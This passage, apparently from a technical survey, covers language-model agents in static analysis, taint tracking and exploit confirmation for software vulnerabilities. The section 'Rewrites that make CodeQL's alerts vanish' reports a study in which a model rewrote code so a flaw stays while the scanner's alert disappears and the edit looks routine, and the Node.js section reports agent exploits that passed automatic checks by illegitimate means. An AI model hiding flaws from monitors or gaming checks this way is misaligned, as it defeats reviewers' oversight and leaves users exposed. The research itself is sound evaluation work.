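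ARQ improves existing queries and doesn't need a known flaw. Wang, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *ARQ*, used it on 12 official CodeQL queries for C and C++, which cover errors such as use-after-free and double free (freeing the same memory twice). One query missed a double free when the two calls were in separate `if` blocks, even though both blocks could run. ARQ works as follows:

1. An agent writes two nearly identical small programs, of which the query should judge one correctly and the other wrongly.
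2. The scaffold runs both programs with a memory checker, which shows whether each really has the flaw.
3. The agent edits the query to correct the mistake.
4. The scaffold reruns the new query on every earlier test program and rejects the edit if it breaks any of them.

The benefit varied with the model and the test set. The table shows how many flawed programs the queries correctly reported.

| Queries | Juliet | FormAI |
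|---|---|---|
| Original CodeQL | 5,110 | 7,009 |
| Refined with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7,957 | 15,406 |
| Refined with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5,489 | 12,805 |
| Refined with GPT-5.4 | 4,946 | 12,457 |

Precision stayed at 98% or higher throughout. When the agents couldn't run the queries or the test programs, their results were worse than those of the original queries in five of six cases. The agents had imagined false positives, and their attempts to fix these removed correct reports.

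The refined queries also found one new bug in each of two widely used libraries, zlib and libpng. The libpng bug is in `pngfix`, a repair tool included with the library. Wang and colleagues don't show that an attacker could trigger either bug. Like noperator's query for ksmbd, a query for double frees doesn't identify where an attacker's input enters the program, because it starts from where the program allocates memory.

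### Labels or queries

Labels are easier to inspect. An IRIS label lists a function, one of its parameters or its return value, and the role assigned to it, so a reviewer who disagrees can delete that one line. Other projects that use the same library can reuse its sink labels. Source labels need more care because each one holds only for a particular attacker, so it would help to record that attacker next to the label.

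Source and sink labels can express only flaws in which data travels from a source to a sink, so they can't describe a use-after-free that involves no untrusted data, or a request handler that forgets to check permissions. Each weakness class also needs its own template. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-symbolic Static Analysis with LLM-generated Vulnerability Patterns*, note that an expert may spend days or weeks on a template before IRIS can begin. In their own system, MoCQ, a model writes complete queries in hours. Across 12 types of flaw, MoCQ found 46 patterns that experts had missed and led to the discovery of 25 new vulnerabilities.

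The drawback is that a query can run without errors and still look for the wrong thing. In one of QLCoder's tests, Claude Code without the extra tools wrote queries that compiled for 95% of flaws but succeeded for only 10%. A reviewer can't easily spot such a mistake by reading the query, and has to run it on programs with known answers, as ARQ does.

*Less Is More* (Narasimhan, 2026) compared the approaches more directly, on 20 code-search tasks for Joern. A model could fill in a fixed form that ordinary software turned into a query, write the query itself, or work as an agent with search tools. With Qwen 2.5 72B, the form gave the right result in 58% of trials, the written query in 43% and the agent in 25%. The models were old, and the experiment didn't test flaws that don't fit the form, because Narasimhan had designed the form to cover all 20 tasks. For flaws that do fit, the results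 support having the model supply the labels and ordinary software write the query.

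## Tracing untrusted data to a dangerous operation

Once the sources and sinks are labelled, a reviewer still has to find out whether data can get from a source to a sink, often through many functions and files. A classical taint analyser applies fixed rules to every statement it can process, while a language-model agent reads the code and follows the data flows that seem worth checking.

### The taint algorithm

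For each statement, the algorithm keeps a set of the values that may hold untrusted data just before the statement runs.

1. Mark the values that come from sources.
2. Apply a transfer rule to each statement. After `x = 5`, `x` has no mark. After `x = y`, it has a mark if `y` had one, and after `x = y + z`, if either did. A sanitiser removes the mark for the sinks it protects.
3. Where paths meet, such as after an `if` or at the top of a loop, keep every mark that arrives along any of them.
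4. At each call, use a summary of the called function, which lists the inputs that can pass a mark to each output.
5. Repeat until no set changes.
6. Report every sink that uses a marked value.

IN(s) is the set before statement s, and OUT(s) is the set after it. IN(s) is the union of OUT(p) over every statement p that can run immediately before s. OUT(s) = f_s(IN(s)), where f_s is the transfer rule for s.

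To build a summary, the analyser marks one parameter at a time, runs the algorithm on the function's body and records which outputs pick up the mark. The outputs include the return value and any memory the function can change through a pointer. If a function is too complicated for this, the analyser can assume that every input reaches every output. Kishor and colleagues note that this summary can never miss a flow. In their example of a request parser with one input and one output, it also loses no precision.

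Marking a whole object is often too imprecise, so many analysers mark individual fields. *IFDS Taint Analysis with Access Paths* (2021) gives an example in which a program stores untrusted text in a field of one object, copies the object and reads the field from the copy. The analysis works backwards from the sink, tracking only that field.

The file-sharing server's thumbnail loader is small enough to analyse by hand. In its image format, each row ends with the length of the next row.

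```c
 1  int load_thumbnail(const char *path) {
 2      struct buf *file = read_file(path);  /* source */
 3      return parse_image(file);            /* calls decode_rows */
 4  }
 5  int decode_rows(struct buf *file) {
 6      char row[4096];
 7      size_t len = 64;                     /* first row */
 8      while (more_rows(file)) {
 9          if (!row_fits(len)) return -1;
10          copy_pixels(row, file, len);     /* sink: len */
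11          len = next_length(file);
12      }
13      return 0;
14  }
```

The source is the return value of `read_file`, because a logged-in user uploaded the file. The sink is the length passed to `copy_pixels`. According to the summaries, `next_length` passes a mark from `file` to its return value, and `copy_pixels` passes a mark from `file` to `row`. The results of `more_rows` and `row_fits` only determine which branch the program takes. Most practical analysers ignore that kind of influence and track only direct flows, according to *Practical Type-Based Taint Checking and Inference (Extended Version)* (2025).

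The mark on `file` passes through `parse_image` into `decode_rows`. The table shows the marked values just before each line of the loop.

| Line | First pass | Second pass | Third pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, loop test | `file` | `file`, `row`, `len` | No change |
| 9, check | `file` | `file`, `row`, `len` | No change |
| 10, copy | `file` | `file`, `row`, `len` (report) | No change |
| 11, next length | `file`, `row` | `file`, `row`, `len` | No change |
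| 12, end of loop | `file`, `row`, `len` | `file`, `row`, `len` | No change |

On the first pass, `len` is still the constant 64 at line 10, so the analyser reports nothing. At line 11, it marks `len` as tainted and carries that mark back to the top of the loop. On the second pass, it reports the copy. The third pass changes nothing, so the analysis stops. The report is a false alarm if `row_fits` rejects every length above 4,096, but the analyser ignores that check because the taint specification doesn't list `row_fits` as a sanitiser.

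The algorithm always stops because the sets only grow and the program has a finite number of values to mark. *Taint Analysis via Heap-Aware Propagation* (2026) proves that the final result of a more elaborate analysis, which also tracks memory, covers every state the program can reach. The result covers the starting state, and no statement can lead from a covered state to an uncovered one, because otherwise another pass would have changed the result.

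### Soundness and its gaps

An analysis is sound if its result covers everything the program could do. A sound taint analysis reports every flow from a labelled source to a labelled sink, and usually some flows that can't happen. In practice, tools give up part of this guarantee. *In Defense of Soundiness*, a 2015 manifesto in Communications of the ACM, reported no known realistic whole-program tool that avoided deliberately unsound choices. It proposed the word "soundy" for tools that treat most of a language soundly but ignore certain well-known features.

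| Difficulty | Example in the file-sharing server | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Function pointers | `parse_image` picks `decode_rows` from a table that the tool can't resolve | The mark never enters the decoder, and the tool misses the flow |
| Reflection (choosing code by name at run time) | A Java version loads the decoder whose name is in a settings file | The same |
| Data stored and read back later | An upload saves a file name in an index, and a nightly job puts that name in a shell command | The tool doesn't connect the write to the read |
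| Missing library model | `next_length` is in a compiled library and has no summary | `len` stays unmarked |
| Infeasible paths | `len` gets its mark only if an option is on, and the copy runs only if it is off | The tool reports a flow that can't happen |

Reporting infeasible paths makes an analysis less precise, but it can still be sound. A tool that tries to remove them with a shortcut, such as dropping long or unlikely-looking paths, gives up soundness because some of those paths may be real.

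The other gaps all have sound solutions in principle. A tool could assume that an unknown call might run any function and pass marks to everything, but it would then report too many flows to be usable. Many tools therefore make the opposite assumption. For example, a JavaScript analyser may assume that `eval`, which runs text as code, does nothing.

These assumptions matter in ordinary programs. According to *Defensive Points-To Analysis*, reflection alone puts about 80% of a collection of 461 Java programs outside published guarantees. *An Experimental Evaluation of Deliberate Unsoundness in a Static Program Analyzer* checked the assumptions of Clousot, an analyser for Microsoft's .NET platform, by running code from six projects. Clousot had analysed 33% of the methods soundly. It had made unsound assumptions in the rest, and test runs violated those assumptions in 2% to 26% of the methods.

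### Rewrites that make CodeQL's alerts vanish

In *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert* (November 2026), Cao, Ding and Xu measured how easily such gaps can hide a known flaw. They started with 172 flows that CodeQL detects in JavaScript packages with confirmed vulnerabilities. For each flow, Claude Opus 4.7 made three independent attempts to rewrite one function so that the flaw remained, the alert disappeared and the change looked like routine maintenance. The model received the alert's source, sink and path but none of CodeQL's rules. One author checked all 514 valid attempts by hand, and another rechecked every success and a tenth of the other attempts.

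Seventy attempts (13.6%) succeeded, and at least one of the three attempts succeeded for 26.2% of the flows. As a control, the same model refactored the same functions without seeing the alert, and CodeQL still reported the original flow after all 516 attempts. The amount of editing doesn't explain the difference, since the successful rewrites changed a median of 3 lines and the control rewrites a median of 14. The risk comes from editing code until an alert goes away, as a developer or an automated repair tool may do.

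CodeQL followed data well through ordinary code. None of the 119 rewrites that mainly added intermediate variables or unpacked a value into new ones succeeded. In 64 of the 70 successes, CodeQL lost the mark inside a library interface it already had a model for. Its model of the `URL` constructor, for example, passes marks to the query part of a web address but not to the path, and this gap accounted for 43 successes. Two other successes called a function through a table at run time, much like the dispatch tables that hide entry points. In every case, restoring the one construct brought the alert back.

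The overall rate therefore depends heavily on one omission. Without the URL gap, 27 of 514 attempts would have succeeded, or 5.3%. But fixing CodeQL's model wouldn't fix other tools. ODGen, an independently built taint analyser, also missed 32 of the 43 successful rewrites that Cao and colleagues could test on it. Of the 30 rewrites that could be tested on CodeQL, ODGen and a simpler pattern scanner, 16 evaded all three. These results are all for JavaScript, and most concern path traversal.

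A reader who knows that a web address contains its path can follow the data through `URL` without a library model. This gives good reason to expect an agent to do better on these rewrites, although Cao and colleagues didn't test an agent. It also means an agent asked to repair a flaw shouldn't treat a clean CodeQL scan as proof of success.

### How an agent traces data

An agent given the thumbnail loader might start at `copy_pixels` and look for where `len` comes from. It opens `next_length` and sees that the number comes from the uploaded file. It then opens `row_fits`, finds a comparison with 4,096, checks that this is also the size of `row`, and concludes that the copy is safe. The agent worked out what `row_fits` does from its code, so nobody had to label it as a sanitiser.

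The agent stops once it reaches a satisfactory answer, so it may miss that another decoder calls `copy_pixels` without the check. Even within one function, it can't follow every path separately, because twenty independent `if` statements in a row produce more than a million paths. The taint algorithm avoids this problem by merging the marks wherever paths meet, so it needs only one set of marks per statement. An agent has no comparable way to keep track unless its scaffold provides one.

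Tracing data without hand-written library models is useful on large platforms. *Towards LLM-Enhanced Android Taint Analysis* (2026) reports that language models identified non-trivial flows in Android apps without a hand-written model of the Android framework. It also suggests that language models may be unnecessary or too expensive for simpler flows, which conventional tools can already trace.

Agents can also look for protection outside the path. *vEcho* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a system for Java, collects alerts from CodeQL, another commercial analyser and its own scanning agent. A second agent investigates each alert with tools for navigating the code. It examines whether a check on the path makes the data safe and whether a project-wide login filter protects the entry point. A review limited to the code around an alert can easily miss such a filter, because it may be in a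 separate configuration file.

On CWE-Bench-Java, vEcho detected 65% of the known flaws, and 59.8% of its reports were false. IRIS did worse on both measures. It detected 45.8% of the flaws, and 84.8% of its reports were false, which matches the earlier GPT-4 results. vEcho also starts with alerts from more tools, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tracing.

Other evidence suggests that models often judge checks badly. *AutoTrace* (Zibaeirad, Vieira and Zimmermann, 2026) assembled 771 pairs of code excerpts. Each pair traces a value to a dangerous operation before and after a fix, and the two versions typically differ by three lines. Seven models were asked whether each excerpt was vulnerable. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 59% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. It recognised 87.5% of the vulnerable excerpts but only 30.5% of the fixed ones, so it mostly reacted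 to the dangerous operation and overlooked the new check. AISLE's test with a corrected FreeBSD function showed the same pattern. The models answered a single prompt and couldn't open other files, and stronger models existed, so a good agent may well do better.

Results also vary by project. In *Exploring Code Analysis* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2023), since extended to 21 models including GPT-5 mini, scores for tracing data ranged from 0 to 1 across projects on a measure that combines precision and recall. The models' answers could also change between runs.

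### The check in Little CMS

Little CMS is a widely used library that converts images between colour formats. To set up a conversion, it needs the byte layout of the pixels and their colour space, such as greyscale or red-green-blue. Each implies a number of colour channels, and the two numbers must match. *Code-Augur* (Luo, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in this code from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA.

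`IsProperColorSpace` compares the colour models of the two descriptions, and matching models normally have the same number of channels. The code then checks the colour space's channel count against the library's internal conversion steps and rejects a mismatch with an error. An agent that reads both checks can reasonably conclude that the channel counts match.

However, `IsProperColorSpace` immediately accepts a byte layout that uses the wildcard `PT_ANY`, and the later check never looks at the byte layout. A crafted colour profile can therefore pair a 13-channel layout with a one-channel colour space. The library sets up the conversion without error, but a function in a different file later loops 13 times over a four-byte buffer and reads past its end.

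A taint analyser would make the opposite mistake with such a check. It would keep the channel count marked as tainted because nobody had labelled `IsProperColorSpace` as a sanitiser. If it could follow the count through the stored conversion, it would report the loop even if the check were perfect. The agent's judgement is more useful when it is right, but the agent has to assess every branch of the check correctly.

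Luo and colleagues point out that running code during an audit doesn't solve this problem by itself, because an agent usually tests only the flaws it suspects and leaves the code it has judged safe untested. Their system, Code-Augur, makes the agent write the assumption behind each "safe" verdict into the program as an assertion, here that the two channel counts are equal. A fuzzer then searches for an input that breaks the assertion. Since the assertion applies to every path that reaches it, the fuzzer can find a path the agent never considered. If the fuzzer finds nothing, the assumption may still be wrong.

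The Little CMS example is an illustration, not a measurement of how often agents accept a bad check. Luo and colleagues tested two Little CMS flaws. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, both Code-Augur and Anthropic's general-purpose agent Claude Code found the same one and missed the other. Whichever of the two the example describes, the plain agent did as well on it as Code-Augur with that model. (With DeepSeek V4 Pro, only Code-Augur found it.)

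Across two benchmarks, using Sonnet 4.6, Code-Augur found 41 of 63 known flaws and Claude Code found 42. Code-Augur also found 76 other bugs, while Claude Code found 38. Broken assertions led to 45 of Code-Augur's 117 findings. An average audit cost $45 with Code-Augur and $16 with Claude Code, so a fairer test would have let Claude Code run two or three times.

### AutoTrace: the model proposes, a graph decides

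Hybrid systems use conventional tools for the steps where models are unreliable. *CMind* (2026) locates memory bugs in C programs from bug reports. Its model decides whether to trace calls or data and names the source and sink, and conventional tools then compute the result. AutoTrace lets the model explore more freely but checks what it proposes.

AutoTrace starts from the commit that fixed a known vulnerability and searches for the statement where the flaw causes damage, which is often in a different function from the fix. It uses a code property graph, which combines a program's syntax, its order of execution and the dependencies between its values.

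1. A model reads the fix and picks out the variables that matter, such as an index that the new code checks.
2. An ordinary program, Joern, extracts the statements in the current function that affect the variable or depend on it.
3. An agent reads them and either proposes a dangerous statement or moves to a caller, a called function or the function that produced the value.
4. The scaffold rejects the proposal unless the graph contains a data path from the variable to the statement, or shows that the variable controls a loop or condition around it. The chain of calls must also connect back to the fix.
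5. If the evidence is ambiguous, another model reviews it. This model can reject a proposal but can't rescue one that failed the graph checks.

In one case, the fix to the font library FreeType added a bounds check to one function, but the faulty read was in another file. The agent followed the index through an intermediate function to the read, and the graph confirmed the path. The agent needed to see only one function's code at a time.

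On 744 known C and C++ vulnerabilities, AutoTrace found the exact dangerous statement in 75.0% of cases, compared with 69.8% for VulTrigger, an earlier rule-based system. AutoTrace's success rate was 78% when the fix and the dangerous statement were in the same function, and fell to between 57% and 59% at the greatest call depths. The model calls cost $0.65 per vulnerability on average, and the median run took 42 minutes, most of it spent building and searching the graph.

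Zibaeirad and colleagues also replaced the exploring agent with a fixed search that used the same graph and checks. On 43 vulnerabilities that crossed function boundaries, the agent found the exact statement in 8 and the fixed search in 2. This suggests that the model's choices help, but the two versions used different models for the final review. In the main results, AutoTrace succeeded on about 66% of all 180 such vulnerabilities, compared with about 19% here, so these 43 were either unusually hard or tested under different conditions.

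The graph checks can reject a false path but can't supply a missing one. If the graph lacks a link because of a function pointer or two names for the same memory, AutoTrace has to reject a correct proposal. On 80 of the 744 vulnerabilities, Joern returned no statements because the graph didn't include the right function or a macro hid the operation. Because AutoTrace starts with a fix, its results show how well it traces a known flaw but give little evidence about whether it could find one in unfamiliar code.

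AutoTrace makes one exception to its rules for memory leaks, where it skips the data-path check and relies mainly on the final model's judgement. A leak happens because the program never releases memory, and a data path cannot prove that a statement is missing.

### Flaws that depend on the order of events

Some flaws that an attacker can trigger involve no untrusted value reaching a sink. Suppose the file-sharing server lets a user cancel an upload from a second connection, and a separate thread serves each connection:

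```c
/* connection A: "cancel" */
free(job->buf);            /* A1 */
job->buf = NULL;           /* A2 */

/* connection B: "upload" */
char *p = job->buf;        /* B1 */
if (p) store(p, data);     /* B2 */
```

The four steps can interleave in six ways. If A finishes before B starts, the pointer is empty and B does nothing. If B finishes before A starts, it writes to valid memory. In the other four orders, B writes to memory that A has already freed. The logoff bug that o3 found in ksmbd was a race of this type.

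A taint analyser reports nothing here, even with perfect labels. The pointer comes from the server's own memory allocator, and the uploaded data may fit the buffer exactly. The attacker controls the timing of two commands, which the marks don't represent. Kishor and colleagues' proofs about data flow explicitly assume that the program has no data races.

Classical program analysis has other methods for flaws of this sort.

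| Flaw | Analysis | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Use after free on one path | Typestate analysis | Whether each operation is allowed in the object's current state, such as "allocated" or "freed" |
| Unprotected access from two threads | Lockset analysis | Whether the threads hold a common lock at every access |
| The same, in a running program | Happens-before analysis, as in ThreadSanitizer | Whether locks or other signals force an order between two accesses |
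| Harmful order of steps | Model checking | Whether any possible order leads to an error |
| Missing permission check | Dominance analysis | Whether every path to an operation passes through the check |
| Missing release | Typestate analysis | Whether every path releases what it allocated |

In the example, a lockset analysis would report that neither thread holds a lock when it uses `job->buf`. If each thread held the same lock across both of its steps, only the two safe orders would be possible. But if the threads took and released the lock separately for each step, all four unsafe orders would still be possible, and lockset analysis would report nothing because the lock would be held during every access.

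A model checker would find the error by trying the different orders in which the threads' steps can run, but the number of orders grows quickly. Two threads with ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways. Model checkers skip orders that don't affect the result, and people usually apply them to a small part of a program. Happens-before tools scale better because they analyze actual runs of a program, but they can miss a race in code that the tests never execute.

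An agent could choose the small part of the code to check. It might find that the "cancel" and "upload" handlers act on the same job, read how the server uses its locks, and pass just those two handlers to a model checker. The checker could then prove that an unsafe order of operations exists, but not that an outsider can cause it. To establish that, the reviewer would still need to know whether the server lets one user open two connections to the same job.

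## Showing that an attacker can reach the flaw

A traced path from an attacker's input to a dangerous operation is a prediction that running the program can test. How much the test shows depends on what the tester runs. Passing bad data straight to one function shows less about whether an attacker can reach the flaw than crashing the server by uploading a file to a normal installation.

### Five grades of evidence

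Suppose a reviewer suspects that `copy_pixels`, which copies each image row in the file-sharing server's thumbnail loader, can write past the end of its buffer. The table lists the evidence they might offer, from weakest to strongest.

| Grade | Evidence | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Call path | A chain of calls leads from `load_thumbnail` to `copy_pixels` | The two are connected | Whether any upload makes the copy run |
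| 2. Data-flow path | The row length in an uploaded file can flow into the copy | By the analyser's rules, the attacker's data may affect the copy | Whether a check stops harmful lengths |
| 3. Direct-call crash | A test program calls `copy_pixels` with a length of 5,000 and crashes | The function fails on those arguments | Whether the server ever passes it such arguments |
| 4. Crash through the entry point | The server crashes when it receives a particular image | Some outside input triggers the flaw | Who can send that input, and whether real installations share the test's settings |
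| 5. Crash in a default deployment | A standard installation crashes when an ordinary user uploads the image | The stated attacker can trigger the flaw | What the attacker gains beyond a crash |

Meeting all of the first three grades doesn't show that an attacker can reach the flaw. The thumbnail loader meets all three, but no upload can cause the overflow if `row_fits` rejects every length above 4,096.

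Grade 3 is not strictly better than grade 2. A direct-call crash shows what the function does with bad arguments but not that an attacker can reach it, so a report that relies on one also needs a data-flow path. Some flaws, such as command injection, don't crash the program, so testers look for another visible effect, like a file that only the injected command would create.

Grade 5 depends on how closely the test installation matches real ones. Shakevsky and colleagues warn that a simulated target can mislead in either direction, for instance when it has to imitate hardware or another company's login service, and they check their test environments by hand. Calling a finding "reproduced" also doesn't establish its grade. OpenAnt reproduced 144 of its last 190 findings in containers, but a container test can call an inner function directly instead of sending a web request.

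### Calling the inner function directly

The most common error is to present grade 3 as grade 4. This test program makes it for the thumbnail loader:

```c
int main(void)
{
    char row[4096];
    struct buf *file = make_buffer(5000);
    copy_pixels(row, file, 5000);   /* crashes */
}
```

The test doesn't prove that an outsider can make the server pass 5,000 to `copy_pixels`, because it skips `decode_rows` and the call to `row_fits` inside it. At most, the test proves that `copy_pixels` has a defect, and it doesn't prove that if the function's documentation tells callers to check the length first.

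Automatic tools make this error on a large scale. OSS-Fuzz is Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source projects. In its experimental companion, OSS-Fuzz-Gen, agents write fuzz harnesses for functions that existing tests rarely run. *FalseCrashReducer* (Amusuo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a harness for LibRaw, a library that reads raw camera photographs. The target function expects a pointer to an image record that other LibRaw functions have already filled in. The harness caused a crash by passing it up to 2,048 random bytes instead, which doesn't show whether a malicious photograph could produce such a record.

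In their example from FlatBuffers, a data-storage library, whether an attacker can reach the flaw depends on the program that uses the library. The function `GetRoot` reads the last two bytes of a buffer without checking that there are two, and a harness crashed it with a one-byte buffer. The project's own command-line tool is safe because it first calls a verification function that rejects anything under three bytes, but a program that skipped this verification would still be at risk.

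Across 1,555 target functions, OSS-Fuzz-Gen produced 5,080 crashes, and its own analysis marked 71% of them as false. Amusuo and colleagues added an agent that reads a crashing function's callers and decides whether the crash could happen from the project's entry points. The agent rejected 61% of the remaining crashes. However, the researchers considered only 10 of the 20 analyses they reviewed reliable, and across three runs on 200 crashes, the agent's verdict stayed the same for 68%. An agent's verdict that a crash is infeasible is therefore useful for sorting reports but not reliable enough to justify closing one.

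Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework*, turn the distinction into a formal rule for libraries. Let H be a harness, b an input and A the place in the library where it crashes. The rule is:

crash(H(b), A) ⇒ there exist H′ and b′ such that crash(H′(b′), A)

Here the harness H′ must use only the library's public functions and follow their rules. If no such harness exists, the crash depends on bypassing the library's defences. No program can decide in general whether such a harness exists, so the QuartetFuzz system checks only a necessary condition, that there is a call path from a public function to the code under test. If it finds no path, it uses an internal function instead, and any resulting crash is only grade 3.

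Calling a public function isn't enough to show that an attacker can reach a flaw, because the harness can still misuse the function. *FuzzAgent* (2026) describes a video encoder harness that declares an image in one of two colour formats but always allocates memory for the smaller one. When it declares the larger format, this mistake makes the encoder read past the end of the buffers. QuartetFuzz prioritises public functions, yet its harnesses caused 44 of the 81 crashes in its trial on 23 projects. It caught these before reporting them. The tool sent 42 reports, including some from extra runs. Maintainers had fixed or confirmed 29 and rejected 2, and 11 were still pending.

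### Which grade does a working harness reach?

In an August 2026 post for APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, the security engineer Niels Provos describes an agent workflow that reads code to form hypotheses and runs the code to test them. One agent uses a journal to choose the next step, and others analyse the source or build tests. A run costs about $30 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and $150 with Opus 4.6.

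Provos defines a proof of concept as an executable harness that triggers the flaw "to prove reachability". The workflow has three kinds: a harness for a single function, a harness for several components, and an end-to-end test in a virtual machine. A single-function harness gives grade 3, because the test supplies the arguments. A multi-component harness may reach grade 4, but only if the data enters where an outsider's data would. An end-to-end test normally gives grade 4, or grade 5 if the machine has standard settings and the test uses only the access an attacker would have.

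| Target | What the workflow did | Grade | What happened with a person's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD's network code | Analysed the code without running it | 2 | A single-function fuzzer, then a crash of a running system (grade 4) |
| A media framework | Built a multi-component harness | 3 or 4 | An end-to-end test (grade 4) |
| A widely used library | Built a harness that triggered a memory error | 3 or 4 | Analysis showing that the flaw allows controlled reads and writes outside a buffer |

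OpenBSD was an early trial on a known flaw. Anthropic had already announced it, and Provos himself had committed the faulty code in 1998. The workflow's container couldn't start an OpenBSD virtual machine, so the agent never ran the code. Provos then steered Opus 4.6 by hand, and its fuzzer found that only two of 4.3 billion sequence numbers triggered the flaw. This shows how grade 3 can help in reaching grade 4.

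Provos reports that the improved workflow ran later investigations without manual steering. That appears true of finding the flaws and building the smaller harnesses, but the end-to-end test of the media framework still needed guidance because test machines with little memory had hidden the crash. For the library, the workflow used the open-weight model GLM 5.1. Provos infers a serious remote risk from the library's wide use on internet-facing systems. Wide use is a good reason to check the programs that depend on the library, but it doesn't show that any of them passes an outsider's data to the faulty calculation.

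### Driving an installed program to the target

Grade 4 is hard to reach because many functions run only after someone has configured the program in a particular way. *Scaling Security Testing by Addressing the Reachability Gap* (Sapia and Böhme, 2026) gives the example of server-side includes, a feature that the web server nginx uses to insert content into pages. To run the code that parses them, a tester has to turn the feature on, put a suitable page in the server's folder, start the server with the new settings and request the page.

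In one study, researchers gave GPT-4 a target function, the call paths leading to it and a budget of $10. The agent could read the source, edit files and write a C program to interact with the target. In one mode, it saw after each attempt which functions had run, and in the other it had a debugger. The researchers first tested it on the five most complex functions in each of five programs, including an FTP server and a Linux file-system driver. It reached 14 of the 25 functions in at least one mode, and 10 of those required steps beyond sending input, such as changing settings or creating files.

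A second experiment used four servers, with 20 target functions in each. Whenever the agent reached a function, the researchers replayed the agent's actions and fuzzed the running program for two hours. The fuzzer waits until the server reads the agent's message, then copies the running process and alters the message in each copy. This method avoids the direct-call error because the altered data still has to pass every later check. The researchers manually chose the point where the message arrived.

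| Program | Targets reached, of 20 | Lines covered by OSS-Fuzz's harnesses | Lines covered by the agent and fuzzer |
|---|---|---|---|
| nginx | 14 | 12,619 | 23,644 |
| dnsmasq | 16 | 539 | 8,048 |
| lighttpd | 17 | 453 | 5,540 |
| mosquitto | 14 | 7,930 | 4,530 |

The gains were largest where the existing harnesses covered only about 500 lines. On mosquitto, a messaging server with 23 hand-written harnesses, the new method covered less code than the harnesses did. Some of the gain may come from running a whole server, which executes start-up code that no attacker's message affects.

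The fuzzing also found a previously unknown flaw (CVE-2025-54318) in dnsmasq, a DNS and DHCP server. The flaw could make the server read outside a buffer and disclose information, and the maintainers have fixed it. This is good evidence for grade 4, from an agent that is now several generations old.

Grade 5 requires more evidence, because the agent had administrator privileges. In the nginx example, an outsider can request the page but can't turn the feature on. The dnsmasq features that Sapia and Böhme list also required configuration changes, such as enabling DHCP, which assigns addresses to devices. Many home routers run dnsmasq with DHCP on, so a flaw there could matter even if a fresh installation leaves it off. A reviewer can settle this by marking each action in the agent's log that the attacker couldn't take and checking whether real deployments already include its effect.

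### Confirming flaws in Node.js packages

*Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (Ni, Christodorescu and Jia, 2026) presents LLMVD.js, a tool that looks for flaws in packages of shared code for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser. The tool uses four agents, all running on GPT-5 mini. The first lists possible flaws, the second discards those it considers unreachable, the third works out what input would trigger each remaining flaw, and the fourth writes and runs an exploit. Ordinary software then checks whether the exploit had a specific effect, such as making the package read a file it should not have been able to read.

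Ni and colleagues compared it with three tools that rely on program analysis, using 517 packages with known flaws of four types.

| Tool | Flaws confirmed, of 517 | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| FAST | 111 | Whole package |
| NodeMedic-FINE | 42 | Handles two of the four types, or 178 of the flaws |
| Explode.js | 61 | Whole package |
| Explode.js | 223 | Told which file to examine |
| LLMVD.js | 433 | Whole package |

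The researchers manually rejected 57 of the 490 LLMVD.js exploits that had passed the automatic check. They didn't manually check the other three tools' exploits, so LLMVD.js's lead may be wider than the table shows. Memorised exploits don't explain much of the result. When the researchers renamed variables and removed comments in a sample of 143 packages, the number of valid exploits fell only from 108 to 107.

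The results were weaker on 260 packages published in December 2025, chosen because a text search found risky code in them. LLMVD.js ran 84 apparently successful exploits, but only 36 were valid. FAST exploited two packages and the other tools none. The invalid exploits either used code outside the public interface, such as tests and examples, or replaced missing parts of the environment with imitations.

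Across the packages with known flaws, including a private set of 259, the researchers rejected 69 exploits that had passed the automatic check. The check can detect an effect but not whether an outsider could have caused it. In 34 of the rejected exploits, the agent had given the package one of JavaScript's own built-in objects, which an attacker normally can't supply. Another 20 replaced parts of the environment, for example by redefining a built-in function, and 11 used non-public code.

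By convention, a package's entry points are the functions it exports, and LLMVD.js treats all of them as reachable. A valid exploit therefore proves that the package mishandles hostile arguments, but not that an attacker can supply them in any particular application that uses it. In the package arpping, for example, an exported function puts a network address into a shell command without cleaning it. A website that passes visitors' text to this function is exposed, but a monitoring script with a fixed list of addresses isn't. Some developers in the private set had assumed that the calling program would clean the input.

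Many data paths that can run may not be vulnerabilities. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested their system, VulnSage, on JavaScript and Java packages in *A Multi-Agent Framework for Automated Exploit Generation with Constraint-Guided Comprehension and Reflection*. VulnSage showed that 672 suspected data paths could run, but only 183 of them were vulnerabilities. For path traversal in JavaScript, only 7 of the 196 paths that could run were vulnerabilities, probably because many packages are meant to open whatever file the caller names.

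*Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examines "skills", small add-ons for language-model agents, from the application's side. A vulnerable package in a skill's list of dependencies rarely gave the skill a flaw that the agent's input could trigger. In one case, the faulty code in the web library aiohttp was reachable, but only a remote client could trigger the flaw. An application therefore needs its own trace from its entry points. The scanner from the internet company Cloudflare has a separate stage for this.

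### When a reproduction fails

A failed attempt may mean that no attacker can reach the flaw, that the test environment lacks something, or that the agent gave up too early. Chen and colleagues examined 40 of VulnSage's failures and found all three. In 21, the original alert was wrong, often because the program sanitized the data along the way. In 9, the test environment lacked software that VulnSage wasn't allowed to install. In the other 10, the input had to meet complicated conditions, such as being text that encodes a valid image, and the agent kept revising an attempt that could never work. The researchers note that starting over might have succeeded.

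Logs help to separate these causes if they record which code ran as well as what the agent wrote.

| Cause | Typical signs | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachable flaw | The input reaches a specific check, which rejects it | Look for a route that avoids the check |
| Missing environment | A package is absent, a service won't start, or the entry point never runs | Repair the set-up and repeat the test |
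| Agent gave up | Nearly identical attempts, repeated file listings, a spent budget | Start again with a new context or different tools |

Sapia and Böhme's published runs show that an agent using up its budget is weak evidence that a function can't be reached. On the four user-space servers in their first experiment, 20 runs failed, each after using its full $10 budget. In 6 of those 20 cases, the agent reached the same function when it worked in the other mode. Three more runs with the debugger reached the target, but the agent didn't notice and kept working. A record of executed functions reveals such a success even if the agent's final message reports a failure.

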